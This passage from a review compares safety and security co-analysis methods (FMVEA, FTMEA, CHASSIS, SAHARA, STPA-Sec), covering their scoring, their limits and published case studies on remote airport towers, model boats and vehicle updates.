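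The table can also become very long. The test stand has three devices, and each could face six threat modes, which makes 18 combinations, not counting failures. If each combination had four effects and two kinds of attacker, as in the excerpt, the team would have to judge 144 scores. Some combinations will be irrelevant, but real vehicles have far more than three devices.

### The risk number

Analysts still have to decide which rows to deal with first. The test stand table lists severity and attack probability separately. Schmittner also applied FMVEA to connected vehicles in 2014, with a telematics unit (the part that links a car to outside networks) as the example. In the steps that Chockalingam and colleagues take from that work, the last one multiplies the two:

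risk number = severity × failure or attack probability

The test stand's severities are words, so they need numbers before anyone can multiply them. If insignificant counts as 1, marginal as 2, critical as 3 and catastrophic as 4, the insider's risk numbers for the four rows are:

- row 1, false measurements: 3 × 8 = 24
- row 2, false condition data: 2 × 9 = 18
- row 3, stolen credentials: 1 × 9 = 9
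- row 4, intercepted configuration: 4 × 8 = 32

This order is sensible because the risk number puts the attack that could wreck the test stand at the top. By probability alone, rows 2 and 3 would come first, although they do the least damage.

Multiplying the scores creates problems that engineers know from ordinary FMEA, where many companies multiply three ratings to obtain a risk priority number (RPN). *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022), on electrical distribution systems, lists the usual criticisms: the calculation has no scientific basis, it gives every factor the same weight, and different combinations can lead to the same product, so a team may ignore a dangerous failure. The last criticism also applies to FMVEA's risk number. With the numbers used above, a catastrophic attack with a probability score of 6, a critical one with a score of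 8 and a marginal one with a score of 12 all come to 24, so a team that relied only on this number would give a destroyed test stand the same priority as some unnecessary maintenance.

The narrow range of the probability score makes this worse. The highest possible score is only three times the lowest, whereas real attacks may differ in likelihood by a factor of thousands. It is safer to sort a long table roughly by risk number and then look at every row with a catastrophic effect, whatever its number. Chockalingam and colleagues also note that FMVEA doesn't extend to risk evaluation, so a team has to set its own threshold for acceptable risk.

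### The limits that the authors admit

FMVEA considers one cause at a time, a restriction it inherits from FMEA. Schmittner and colleagues warn that analysts could overlook attacks with several stages, in which the attacker has to compromise one system to reach another.

Row 3 of their table illustrates the danger. Stolen login credentials receive the lowest severity because the theft doesn't directly disturb anything. But the authors add that an attacker could use the credentials to get into the measuring device. If the attacker also bypassed the rule that configuration data can be changed only on site, they could produce the conflicting settings of row 4 without entering the plant, with catastrophic consequences. An analyst can reduce this problem by rating each row according to the worst outcome it makes possible, but many rows would then receive the highest severity.

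The authors suggest supplementing FMVEA with fault trees and attack trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and branches down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. Chockalingam and colleagues describe the extended component fault tree, which combines the two. The analyst attaches an attack tree wherever an attack could also cause a failure, then looks for the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the unwanted event. A three-step chain appears as one set of three events, whereas an FMVEA would spread it over three rows.

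A second limit is that the scores from 4 to 12 are not calibrated against failure rates. An engineer may know that a sensor drifts out of range about once in 100,000 hours of operation, but the method has no way to convert that figure into a score. The drifting sensor and the impostor in row 1 can share a severity rating, but a team can't tell from the table which is more likely. This is a serious gap in a method meant to consider failures and attacks together. The extended component fault tree avoids the conversion. It gives a set of failures a probability, a set of attacks a rating, and a mixed set both.

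Calibration would require data on how often attacks happen, and in 2014 very little existed for industrial systems. The authors cite an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put three decoys on the internet: a simulated waterworks, an imitation of a factory's temperature controller, and a server posing as an industrial machine's control panel. After filtering out automated attacks, the company counted 39 targeted ones in the first 28 days. The authors advise against using such figures in a quantitative analysis. A decoy exists to attract attackers, and an attempt on it isn't the same as a successful attack on a protected plant. The count suggests that attacks on exposed industrial equipment weren't rare, but it doesn't show how to score a particular attack.

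The scores also go out of date. Schmittner and colleagues expect attack probabilities to change as methods improve and knowledge spreads, so security measures need updating more often than safety measures. In a later article, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues recommend repeating the threat modelling in every phase of development and in operation, adding detail each time. Teams would keep the threats and remedies they find in a shared catalogue and reuse it in other projects. This would also save work on the long tables, since a measuring device or a mobile connection faces similar threats in many products.

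The third limit is that the attacker has to be human, because motivation and capabilities describe a person. The authors leave viruses and similar programs to further research. A virus that spreads by itself may stop a test stand that its creator has never heard of. An analyst could score the creator instead, with 1 for motivation because the stand is only an opportunity target. But that lowers the total even though this kind of attack doesn't depend on the creator's interest in the victim.

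These limits suit the qualitative, high-level analysis early in the design for which Schmittner and colleagues recommend FMVEA. Engineers have since applied FMVEA to railway control and, in a comparison with CHASSIS, to over-the-air software updates for cars.

### FTMEA: when one remedy helps with both

FMVEA lists failures and attacks side by side but doesn't calculate how a measure against one affects the other. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) attempts this for car chips. Its table also contains failure modes and threat modes, and the framework adds cross-domain correlation factors, which are numbers for how strongly the two sides influence each other.

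The calculation starts from the RPN of the ordinary FMEA:

RPN = S × O × D

S stands for severity, O for occurrence and D for detection, and each usually runs from 1 to 10. A high D means the existing controls are unlikely to detect the problem, so it raises the risk. FMVEA has no such factor, so it doesn't account for whether anyone would notice an attack in time.

Armato and colleagues replace D with a corrected value, D<sub>corr</sub>, and recalculate the RPN. They calculate D<sub>corr</sub> from a matrix whose entries, C<sub>ij</sub>, are the correlation factors for failure modes and threat modes that have the same effect. For example, a failure with S = 8, O = 3 and D = 6 has an RPN of 144. If a measure against attackers would also reveal this failure and so reduce D to 2, the RPN drops to 48.

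The paper's example is a chip that sends a sensor's data to one of a car's control units. A register in the chip stores calibration values such as gain and offset, which determine how the chip converts the raw signal into a reading. A wrong value distorts every reading, so the car might brake for no reason or misjudge an object in front of it. Either a circuit fault or an attacker can change the register, with the same effect on the sensor.

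The chip has protection against both. A parity check, which tests whether the stored bits still add up as they should, is meant for faults. A lock that someone has to open before writing to the register is meant for attackers. The authors look at how far the lock also helps against two of the failure modes:

- In the failure mode they label FM2, the chip writes to the register when it shouldn't. The parity check notices this only some of the time when several bits are wrong. The lock covers it completely, because an accidental write can't get past it either.
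- In FM3, the logic that handles writing is faulty. The lock covers this partially, because its alarm can observe the interface through which the writing takes place.

The RPN falls for both failure modes. Armato and colleagues conclude that an ordinary FMEA had overestimated these risks, and that the team can skip additional measures and concentrate on the failures that the lock doesn't help with.

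The factors come from the structure of the circuit. Engineers have long rated circuits for controllability, how easily someone can set a given point to a chosen value from outside, and observability, how easily they can read that point. If a safety mechanism and a security mechanism can observe many of the same points, each is likely to detect problems the other was built for, and the correlation is positive. The authors measured this on the gate-level netlist, the complete list of a chip's logic elements and connections, with a synthesis tool and their own proprietary scripts. In general, they also want to use expert judgement in setting the factors and to validate them by injecting faults and attacks.

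This is a firmer basis than FMVEA's scores from 1 to 3, since two engineers with the same netlist and scripts should get the same factor. But the scripts are proprietary, so other companies can't check them. The method also needs a detailed circuit, which exists only late in development, whereas FMVEA works with a list of functions. According to the paper, accurate factors take considerable resources, particularly in early design.

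There is little evidence that the factors are correct. Armato and colleagues regard the changes in the RPN as strong evidence that the method is valid, because they can trace each change back to a particular factor. This traceability helps people review the analysis, but any formula's result can be traced to its inputs, whether or not those inputs are correct. The factors' correctness depends on how often the lock's alarm actually responds to a faulty write. Armato and colleagues base the factors in the example on structural analysis alone, and they leave the comparison with dynamic simulations to future work.

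Both corrections in the example also lower the risk, although the framework is presented as a way to uncover risks that separate analyses hide. The lower figures could even hide a risk. If the team relies on the lock to stop accidental writes and leaves out another safety measure, the lock becomes the only strong protection against both accidental writes and the attack. An attacker who disables it then also removes the protection against ordinary faults. The occurrence rating doesn't reflect this, because the example sets it to 1, the lowest value, on the grounds that the lock prevents the attack. A team that uses FTMEA should therefore recalculate the RPN assuming the shared measure has failed before it decides to leave out any other measure.

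## How does CHASSIS use misuse cases to find safety and security requirements?

CHASSIS starts from what people do with a system, whereas SAHARA starts from a vehicle's hazards and FMVEA from a list of components. Analysts first describe normal use, then ask how each use could go wrong through an accident or an attack, and write requirements to prevent or limit the harm.

The developers first tried the method on a remote airport control tower, which suits this approach well. The controller works away from the airport, watches the runway on screens, talks to pilots by radio and operates equipment such as the runway lights over a network. Each of these tasks can fail by accident and relies on equipment that an attacker might reach.

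Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, divide CHASSIS into eight steps, which fall into three stages:

- In steps 1 to 3, analysts draw use cases and sequence diagrams of the system in normal operation.
- In steps 4 to 6, they draw misuse cases, describe them in writing and work out how each harm unfolds.
- In steps 7 and 8, they summarise the harms in a table and define the requirements.

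### Describing normal use

A use case diagram for the tower would show the controller as a stick figure joined to ovals labelled with tasks such as "watch the runway", "transmit a radio message" and "adjust the runway lights". Analysts also fill in a form for each use case to describe how the task works, because the diagram doesn't show this.

Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018), in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, evaluated CHASSIS with two suppliers to air traffic management. Their *Addendum* to the article includes the form that a supplier of radio systems helped to complete for "transmit a radio message". Its main entries are:

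- **Trigger:** the controller presses the transmit button.
- **Basic path:** software turns the controller's voice into data packets, a server passes them to the right radio, and the radio converts them into an analogue signal and sends it to the antenna.
- **Exception:** a network failure would stop all communication, so the system has two networks.
- **Preconditions:** the controller has set the correct frequency, and the channel is free.
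- **Assumption:** if the system fails, the controller will notice.

Preconditions and assumptions are worth writing down because a harm often begins when one of them turns out to be false.

A sequence diagram shows the same task as an exchange of messages. Each person or component has a vertical line, time runs down the page, and an arrow from one line to another stands for a message.

### Looking for harm

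Analysts add each harm to the use case diagram as a misuse case, and link it to the use case it threatens and to its cause, called the misactor. The misactor can be a faulty component, an attacker or a person who makes a mistake.

To find the harms, participants combine each use case with guidewords from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older safety technique. The two suppliers used "no" and "late" to look for accidents and "other" to look for attacks, but any of these words can prompt both. Applied to "watch the runway" in a remote tower, they might produce the following:

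| Guideword | Harm | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The screens go blank | A camera loses power | Someone cuts the data link |
| Late | The picture lags behind events | The network is overloaded | Someone floods the network with traffic |
| Other | The screens show the wrong scene | A technician swaps two camera cables | Someone replays an old recording |

In the radio workshop, participants also considered how each attack would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, three of the properties on the STRIDE checklist.

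Analysts write up each misuse case on a form similar to the one for use cases, with extra fields for the misuser's profile and for mitigation points, the places where someone or something could stop the harm. They also diagram the harm as a sequence of events. A failure sequence diagram covers an accident, marking the failure in red and following its effects on later messages and the people who receive them. A misuse sequence diagram covers an attack and shows the attacker's steps, including any that keep the controller from noticing or intervening.

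### One harm from use case to requirement

Analysts can follow one harm from the radio workshop through most of the process. That harm also applies to a remote tower, whose controller talks to pilots over the same kind of radio.

The participants considered the guideword "no" and the use cases for transmitting and receiving messages, and one of them suggested "double transmission". In this misuse case, all the equipment works as designed. The controller and a pilot both believe that the channel is free, as the form for the use case requires, and press their transmit buttons at the same moment. The channel can carry only one message at a time, so neither hears the other. The participants also assumed that the two messages are equally long, so neither speaker hears the end of the other's message and both may believe that their own got through.

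The participants drew a failure sequence diagram with lines for the controller, the pilots and the channel, and used it to discuss how someone could detect the overlap. They then recorded three mitigation points on the misuse case form:

- Pilots in another aircraft may hear the overlap and warn the speakers. This is possible because aircraft radios use amplitude modulation, which makes two simultaneous transmissions audible as a tone.
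- The receiver can detect the overlap and inform the voice communication system, provided that the transmissions don't start at exactly the same time. The participants expected it to need a difference of a few milliseconds.
- A procedure can tell the speakers to repeat a message after a certain time.

They summarised the harm in a HAZOP table:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Voice communication system |
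| Parameter | Safety-related messages from the controller to the pilots |
| Guideword | No |
| Cause | Both sides start transmitting at the same time on a channel that carries one message at a time |
| Consequence | The controller doesn't know that the pilots missed the message, and they don't follow the instruction in time |
| Hazard | Two aircraft are on a collision course, or one is flying towards an obstacle |
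| Recommendation | The three mitigation points |

The participants needed some help separating the cause, the consequence and the hazard. The description of a hazard has to cover the whole air traffic situation, because a lost radio message is dangerous only if an aircraft needed the instruction in it.

The workshop's safety assessment ended with this table. To complete the eighth step, a team could write a requirement such as "the voice communication system must alert the controller when two transmissions overlap". For overlaps that the receiver can't detect, a second requirement could be "if the pilots don't confirm a safety instruction within a set time, the controller must repeat it". For a remote tower, the team would also have to check how soon the controller could see on the screens that an aircraft hadn't followed an instruction.

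### Comparing the safety and security measures

A team can't settle these requirements until it has also considered attacks. The radio participants thought of attackers who regularly cause double transmissions, block communication or impersonate the controller. To notice such attacks, they suggested overlap detection, which they had already proposed as a safety measure.

The other measures don't carry over as easily. Repeating a message works when transmissions overlap by accident, but an attacker can transmit again whenever the controller speaks. The team might therefore add a requirement for a second frequency. The participants also asked whether overlap detection could create new hazards, and mentioned false alarms. An attacker could make this problem worse by setting off the alarm until controllers ignore it.

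Impersonation could create a conflict between safety and security requirements. Security engineers might want radios to reject any message from an unverified sender. Safety engineers would probably object, because a pilot whose equipment had failed couldn't then call for help. The team could compromise by having the radio play the message with a warning that the sender is unverified. The addendum doesn't mention any discussion of such conflicts in either workshop.

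Teams also need to record why they made each compromise, so that anyone who later removes the warning to simplify the radio can see that both a safety requirement and a security requirement depend on it. *Investigating fulfilment of traceability requirements in a combined process* (2015) proposes an approach called SaTrAP for recording such links, and applies it with CHASSIS to a remote tower.

### Who has to take part

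Raspotnig and colleagues argue that safety experts, security experts and developers can't do this work by themselves, because modern systems span several organisations and fields. For the remote tower, the group should include controllers and probably pilots, who know what they would do if a message went missing. The technicians who maintain the cameras and network would also be useful. Considering security can also bring in people whom a safety team wouldn't have invited. PAS 11281, a vehicle specification described in the University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, states that security concerns can affect which stakeholders are involved.

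The group also needs a facilitator who knows the diagrams and someone to take notes. In the workshop with the second supplier, which makes airport lighting systems, the participants mentioned conditions that belonged on the misuse case form, such as weather, time of day and phase of flight. They had no time to fill in the form, and the diagrams captured little of this. Raspotnig and colleagues suggest completing the form during the discussion so these details aren't lost.

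### The workshops with two suppliers

The researchers evaluated whether the same concepts suit both safety and security, and whether CHASSIS is easy to use and useful. Both suppliers were small or medium-sized companies. Before the workshops, one of the researchers prepared use cases and sequence diagrams of each system. The participants corrected these, assessed safety, and then assessed security.

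| | Radio systems | Airport lights |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two, with 25 and 15 years in the IT industry | Three, with 22, 20 and 10 years in the IT industry |
| Safety assessment | 64 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Accidental harms | Communication failure, double transmission, interference | Runway lights don't adjust, or adjust late |
| Security assessment | 35 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Deliberate harms | Someone impersonates the controller, causes regular double transmissions or blocks communication | An insider controls the lights from a substation on the airfield or through the airport's computer network |

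All five participants had experience with safety assessments but little with security, yet they quickly adopted an attacker's point of view. The lighting engineers worked out how an insider could turn off the runway lights without the controller being able to intervene, and identified the last ten seconds before touchdown as the most critical time.

Sequence diagrams worked particularly well for this group. The group recognised its own system at once and noticed that the researchers had wrongly included some servers. An engineer who already knew this kind of diagram led most of the drawing. The radio engineer found it harder to draw a failure sequence diagram because he wasn't used to time running down the page, but he used the unfinished diagram to lead a good discussion about overlapping transmissions.

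Other difficulties came from the method itself. Participants weren't always sure how much technical detail a misuse case should contain. The guideword "other" was ambiguous when they combined it with "adjustment of runway lights", since it could mean a different adjustment or different lights. The radio group found it hard to complete the misuser's profile for double transmission, because the people who cause it aren't misusing anything. The lighting group had trouble with the colours in the diagram of the insider's attack, because red marks harmful events, but lights that go out on command are behaving as designed.

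Four of the five participants later completed a questionnaire. They agreed most strongly that CHASSIS helped people discuss the system and reach a common understanding of it. They also found CHASSIS easy to learn and would consider using it again. The radio engineers worried that diagrams of complicated systems could become too complex. One lighting engineer doubted that CHASSIS was better than a conventional FMEA, and warned that it could take too much time unless companies merged it with their existing analyses.

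### What the combination gained

Raspotnig and colleagues conclude that handling safety and security together helps because people can reuse techniques, information and knowledge. In the workshops, the radio group first treated double transmission as an accident, then as a method of attack. The lighting group kept the weather and operating conditions from its safety scenario on the whiteboard and used them again for the insider.

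The shorter security assessments are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Both took about half as long as the safety assessments, but in the radio workshop the group skipped the misuse case form, which had taken most of the safety assessment's time apart from the diagrams. The group drew the two diagrams no faster the second time. They took about 33 minutes in the security assessment, compared with 29 in the safety assessment (17 for the misuse case diagram and 12 for the failure sequence diagram), even though the researchers finished the misuse sequence diagram after the workshop.

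The lighting group spent 59 minutes on the safety diagrams and less than 30 on the security diagrams. But safety always came first, so the participants had also practised the techniques by the time they reached security. A trial in which some groups started with security, or different people did the second assessment, could separate the benefit of shared knowledge from that of practice.

In two workshops, experienced safety engineers learned the diagrams and identified plausible harms in less than two hours. Nobody analysed the same systems for safety and security separately, so the workshops don't show whether CHASSIS finds more harms than separate analyses would. The researchers who ran the workshops had also helped develop the method, which may have made the sessions run more smoothly and the participants' answers more favourable. No controllers or pilots took part, although the method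 is meant to bring such people together.

The workshops tested the search for harms much more than the writing of requirements. Of the four assessments, only the radio group's safety assessment produced a misuse case form and a HAZOP table. Raspotnig and colleagues call for better documentation, with more detailed guidance on finding requirements and connecting them to the system's functions. The developers released a draft *CHASSIS guideline* in November 2012, after the radio workshop in March of that year.

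A fuller analysis also takes much longer than the workshops did. Torkildson and colleagues applied CHASSIS to a remotely operated model boat that its makers planned to make autonomous. The work took 82.5 hours, including 20.5 hours for the HAZOP table. They add that later steps become difficult if the original use case is too broad, so a team should choose tasks such as "transmit a radio message" over "control the airport".

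### Harms without scores

CHASSIS produces a list of harms but has no scale for ranking them. The participants in the radio workshop left the risk column of their HAZOP table empty. They chose double transmission for closer study because one of them argued that it was harder to detect and mitigate than the other harms. His colleague replied that other communication failures could go undetected too. With only three harms to compare, they could settle the matter by agreement, but this would be impractical for a hundred.

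Torkildson and colleagues suggest using CHASSIS to find the harms and then FMVEA to compare some of them. For example, an analyst could score deliberate double transmission by treating the open radio frequency as a public network (3) and the equipment as standard (3), and assuming a mildly interested attacker (2) with medium capabilities (2). These add up to an attack probability score of 10 out of 12. Multiplying this by a severity of 4 for a possible collision gives a risk number of 40 out of 48.

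This reply solves only part of the problem. The same harm can occur by accident, and an airport could estimate how often from its radio recordings. FMVEA's scores aren't calibrated against such frequencies, so the team would still have to judge for itself how to rank the accident against the attack. FMVEA also rates individual components, whereas double transmission results from the interaction of two people and a radio, all working normally. An analyst could enter it in the table under the radio channel, but probably wouldn't have found it by asking how the channel could fail.

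### When the result depends on who is in the room

Torkildson and colleagues consider CHASSIS more dependent on expert judgement than the other methods they tried, and warn that another group might reach different results. In the radio workshop, for example, participants who knew how overlapping signals sound on an aircraft radio suggested that other pilots could warn the speakers. A group without that knowledge would have missed this mitigation point.

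Guidewords are meant to reduce this dependence, but they can't replace missing knowledge. The radio participants began with "late", discussed possible delays and then thought of a communication failure. They changed the guideword to "no" because it fit that failure better. "Late" had started a useful discussion, but the participants relied on what they already knew to identify the harm.

One of the lighting engineers raised a related objection, that CHASSIS doesn't seem to ensure that a team finds every risk. He suggested considering each of the system's requirements that affects safety or security. Raspotnig and colleagues propose listing every combination of guideword and use case, perhaps automatically. Either approach would show which questions a team had skipped, although the answers would still depend on its members.

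The written forms are another safeguard because they record assumptions. A second group that reads "the transmissions don't start at exactly the same time" can ask a radio specialist how often that is true, but it can't question an assumption that nobody wrote down. The workshops mostly skipped these forms, even though they matter most when other people have to check the result.

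## What have comparisons of the methods found?

Few researchers have applied two of these methods to the same system. *A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS* (Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to over-the-air updates, in which a manufacturer sends new software to cars through a mobile network. Each of the four researchers had already co-written a paper that introduced FMVEA or applied it to vehicles, so they knew FMVEA much better than CHASSIS.

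They compared the methods on six points: level of abstraction, whether repeated analyses give comparable results, reuse of the material, scope, suitability for rating risks, and how well each method copes with a changing context. Working time and the number of hazards found aren't on the list. Torkildson and colleagues summarise the results alongside their own:

- CHASSIS works at a high level and suits the concept phase, when a team knows little about the system. FMVEA needs at least a list of the system's elements and the connections between them.
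- With CHASSIS, participants can bring in risks that don't follow from the system model. An FMVEA depends more on the accuracy of that model.
- FMVEA is more likely than CHASSIS to give comparable results when a new group repeats the analysis.
- FMVEA rates risks, and CHASSIS mostly lists them.
- CHASSIS adapts more easily to new uses and surroundings, whereas analysts have to update an FMVEA when the design changes.

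On reuse, Torkildson and colleagues point to the word lists that both methods rely on. A team can use the same failure modes, STRIDE categories or HAZOP guidewords in its next project, but anything missing from the list will be missing there too.

The update study probably understates what FMVEA can do. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, object that the study treats the whole vehicle as one component, alongside parties such as manufacturers and governments. At that level, a row can record that the car installs a forged update, but not which control unit should have checked it. Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but their objection is reasonable because FMVEA's main advantage is that it analyzes individual parts.

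### Which stages the methods cover

A 2017 survey by Chockalingam and colleagues lists the applications of seven combined methods. Updates were still the only system to which more than one of the methods had been applied. The survey lists three other systems for FMVEA and one other for CHASSIS. For SAHARA, it lists only the battery management system.

The survey divides risk assessment into three stages. All seven methods cover the first, identifying risks. Only the Unified Security and Safety Risk Assessment covers the last, risk evaluation. Its developers tried it on a cooling system in a nuclear power plant.

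FMVEA covers the middle stage, risk analysis, but CHASSIS doesn't. The preprint is inconsistent about how many of the seven methods cover it. The text gives five, but the table marks only four: FMVEA, the unified method and two that combine fault trees with attack trees. The fifth is probably SAHARA, because it uses two ratings.

Chockalingam and colleagues compared published descriptions of the methods rather than the results of using them. They included a method if someone had applied it to at least one real case or example with a control system, regardless of how well it worked. They used the 2015 update study as their source for CHASSIS, so their table dates the method three years too late. Their main criticism is that none of the seven methods uses live information from the running system to keep its risk ratings current.

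### What each method found on a boat

Torkildson and colleagues produced the most detailed comparison, using ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. They applied FMVEA first, then STPA together with STPA-Sec, and CHASSIS last. They didn't include SAHARA.

STPA-Sec, which Martin and colleagues used on the battery, extends the safety method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to cover attacks. Analysts start from unacceptable losses, such as a collision, draw a diagram of who controls what, and ask when giving a command, failing to give it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous.

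| | FMVEA | CHASSIS | STPA with STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the analysis | The embedded computer | Operating and monitoring the boat remotely | Commands for position, speed, course and access |
| Total hours | 55 | 82.5 | 105 |
| Hours that include work on mitigations | None listed | 15 | 23 |
| Example of a hazard | The connection fails | The operator starts before completing the safety procedures, and delayed feedback makes the commands late | The operator sets a route while the dock is closed to the boat because other ships are leaving |

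FMVEA's total is much lower than the others, partly because the analysts recorded the work in the third row only for the other two methods. Without that row, the totals are 55 hours for FMVEA, 67.5 for CHASSIS and 82 for SAHARA. FMVEA is still the quickest, but CHASSIS takes about 23% longer instead of 50%. The subjects also differ in size, and Torkildson and colleagues warn against comparing the hours directly.

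The methods differed more clearly in the kinds of hazard the analysts found than in the hours they took. With FMVEA, the analysts mostly found failures and attacks that concern one component, such as a lost connection or a jammed wireless link. CHASSIS helped them find hazards in the order of operations, and STPA helped them find hazards in interactions between several components or people. The sequence of the trials may have contributed to these differences. The analysts had already studied the boat twice before they used CHASSIS, so experience may explain some of the hazards they found with it.

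Torkildson and colleagues also found that a team can fill in the failures and attacks in FMVEA's shared table separately, without asking how they affect each other. CHASSIS makes joint analysis easier because the team can combine the safety and security misuse cases in one diagram. STPA-Sec also concentrates on the interaction between safety and security, but analysts may miss a weakness that doesn't affect any command, such as poor encryption of stored data.

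Torkildson and colleagues prefer STPA to CHASSIS for systems with many sensors. CHASSIS uses sequence diagrams, which suit messages that follow one another, but an autonomous boat has to combine readings that arrive together. The researchers expect none of the methods to be sufficient for a boat that can learn, but argue that STPA and CHASSIS might do better than FMVEA because the boat's operation looks the same from outside however its makers build the software. These are predictions, since ReVolt had no learning functions to analyse.

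### SAHARA in a platoon of vehicles

*Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, by Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, applies SAHARA, FMVEA, CHASSIS and STPA-Sec to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel. A roadside unit sends a speed limit to the leading vehicle, which passes it on to the others by radio.

They found SAHARA's way of rating risks sophisticated, but SAHARA was the only method that gave them no clear direction on where to look for risks. FMVEA directs analysts to single components, CHASSIS to interactions between subsystems, and STPA-Sec to control loops. Because FMVEA focuses on single components, a team may list weaknesses in every one and still miss a critical threat to the whole system. In a vehicle platoon, for example, a forged speed limit could reach every vehicle through radios that all work correctly.

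The comparison also rates the repeatability of results as high for FMVEA and SAHARA and low for CHASSIS and STPA-Sec. These ratings are Cioroaica and colleagues' opinion of what would happen if several teams did the analysis. SAHARA's high rating is hard to reconcile with their other finding. Two teams may give the same threat similar scores because the scales are fixed, but they may start with different threats if the method doesn't direct their search.

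Their effort ratings are low for FMVEA, medium for CHASSIS and SAHARA, and high for STPA-Sec. They didn't measure hours, and they cite the boat study as support. That study can't support the rating for SAHARA, so none of these comparisons measured how long a SAHARA analysis takes.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify the methods. Cioroaica and colleagues call SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS bottom-up because analysts using them divide the system into parts, functions or behaviours. Yu and colleagues call only SAHARA and FMVEA component-based, and group CHASSIS with the STPA methods because it starts at a higher level and emphasises interactions. The second grouping better fits the results of the boat study, in which analysts using CHASSIS and those using STPA both found hazards that involved the operator as well as the equipment.

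### Counting requirements for a driverless fleet

In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) compared CHASSIS with cybersafety, their own group's method, which is built on STPA and STPA-Sec. Like the 2015 study, theirs concerned over-the-air updates, but for a fleet of self-driving vehicles that carry paying passengers. Lee's earlier MIT master's thesis on such vehicles is *A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles*.

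They counted the requirements that each method produced:

| Subject of the requirements | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| The fleet operator's IT systems | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Elsewhere in the article the total for cybersafety is 44. Either figure is about twice the total for CHASSIS, but only three of the 25 additional requirements in the table concern the vehicle itself. Most of the rest concern the organisations around it. For instance, cybersafety led the analysts to ask whether the fleet operator's contract obliges the software supplier to fix vulnerabilities promptly. A carmaker that wants to know what to change in the car would gain much less from the longer list.

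Counting requirements also gives them all equal weight. Cybersafety's requirements include limiting the file size of updates and separating the networks for safety-critical functions from other networks, and the second probably matters far more. CHASSIS produced requirements that cybersafety didn't, including tamper-proof design for critical features and a way to identify wrong or outdated updates sent by mistake. Lee and Madnick therefore suggest adding CHASSIS models to the later stages of a cybersafety analysis.

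The studies disagree about how much expertise the methods require. Cioroaica and colleagues consider domain expertise necessary for CHASSIS, and Torkildson and colleagues found that it relies heavily on expert judgement. Lee and Madnick observed that neither of the methods they compared requires in-depth knowledge of the system for a high-level analysis. Both views may be right, because a person can suggest "the update arrives late" without knowing the system, but needs to know it to say how late is dangerous.

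Lee and Madnick then tested cybersafety's recommendations against a real attack. In experiments that began in 2013, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked several car models. They took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely by getting into its entertainment system and sending commands from there to the steering and brakes. Lee and Madnick conclude that the recommendations would probably have reduced this risk. The requirement to separate the networks, for example, addresses the route the attackers used.

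Checking an analysis against a real attack is a better test than counting its results. But this attack was famous before the analysis began, and analysts who know how a car was hacked are likely to recommend something that would have stopped it. A stronger test would use an incident the analysts hadn't heard of and apply the same check to the requirements from CHASSIS.

### Comparisons without an answer key

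Nobody had a complete list of the hazards in the updates, the boat or the platoon, so these studies can't show what share of them each method missed. A longer list might mean that a method is more thorough, or that its analysts split the same problem into more entries. Torkildson and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, but argue that the main differences between the methods would remain if others repeated the work. That is plausible for the kinds of hazard found, which follow from where each method directs attention, but less certain for the hours spent, which depend on the analysts and what they choose to analyse.

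Each study also covers a single system, and in two of the four the authors had helped develop one of the methods. The 2015 study reports several advantages of CHASSIS over FMVEA, its authors' own method, which makes those findings more believable. Lee and Madnick's study favoured their own method, so an independent repetition would be more valuable there.

New methods continue to appear with the same kind of evidence. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* combines the HARA and the TARA in one process, rates both kinds of risk with a single matrix, and converts the results into an ASIL and a security level. Its case study is an emergency braking system on the developers' own experimental vehicle. The case study shows that the developers could carry out the method, but it doesn't show that the method finds more than SAHARA would.

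Researchers who work with formal models have compared them using a common example. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) modelled a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire, in each of 14 formalisms where possible. They left out SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS, which they class as text-based. They found that none of the 14 had introduced new ways to represent how safety and security affect each other, or to measure the trade-off. A similar exercise for the text-based methods could give several teams the same system to analyse, with problems known only to the organisers. It would also test the claims about repeatability.

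None of the four studies examines whether a method fits into a company's ordinary work. *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems* (Fockel, Schubert and colleagues) reports that companies still analyse safety and security separately, and that existing combined methods don't define how the two groups of engineers should work together. The article, two of whose authors work at BMW, proposes a partly automated alternative.

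The evidence supports choosing a method by what the team already has. CHASSIS suits a team with an idea for a system and the right people to discuss it, while FMVEA suits one that has a list of components and needs to set priorities. SAHARA suits a team that has already done a HARA, although this is based more on its design than on tests. Torkildson and colleagues suggest using CHASSIS and FMVEA together, which also fits the results, but they didn't try it.

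### The three methods side by side

| | SAHARA | FMVEA | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The vehicle's functions and the hazards from an ordinary HARA | A list of components and their connections | Use cases, which describe what people do with the system |
| How threats enter | Analysts apply STRIDE to a diagram of the system | The STRIDE categories serve as threat modes for each component | Analysts apply guidewords to each use case and consider attackers as a cause |
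| Order of safety and security | Safety first, then security, then back to safety for threats with criticality above 2 | No fixed order | No fixed order |
| Output | Hazards with safety goals, and a list of rated threats | One table of failures and attacks with their effects | Misuse cases, sequence diagrams, a HAZOP table and requirements |
| Scoring | An ASIL for each hazard and a SecL for each threat | Severity multiplied by the probability score | None |
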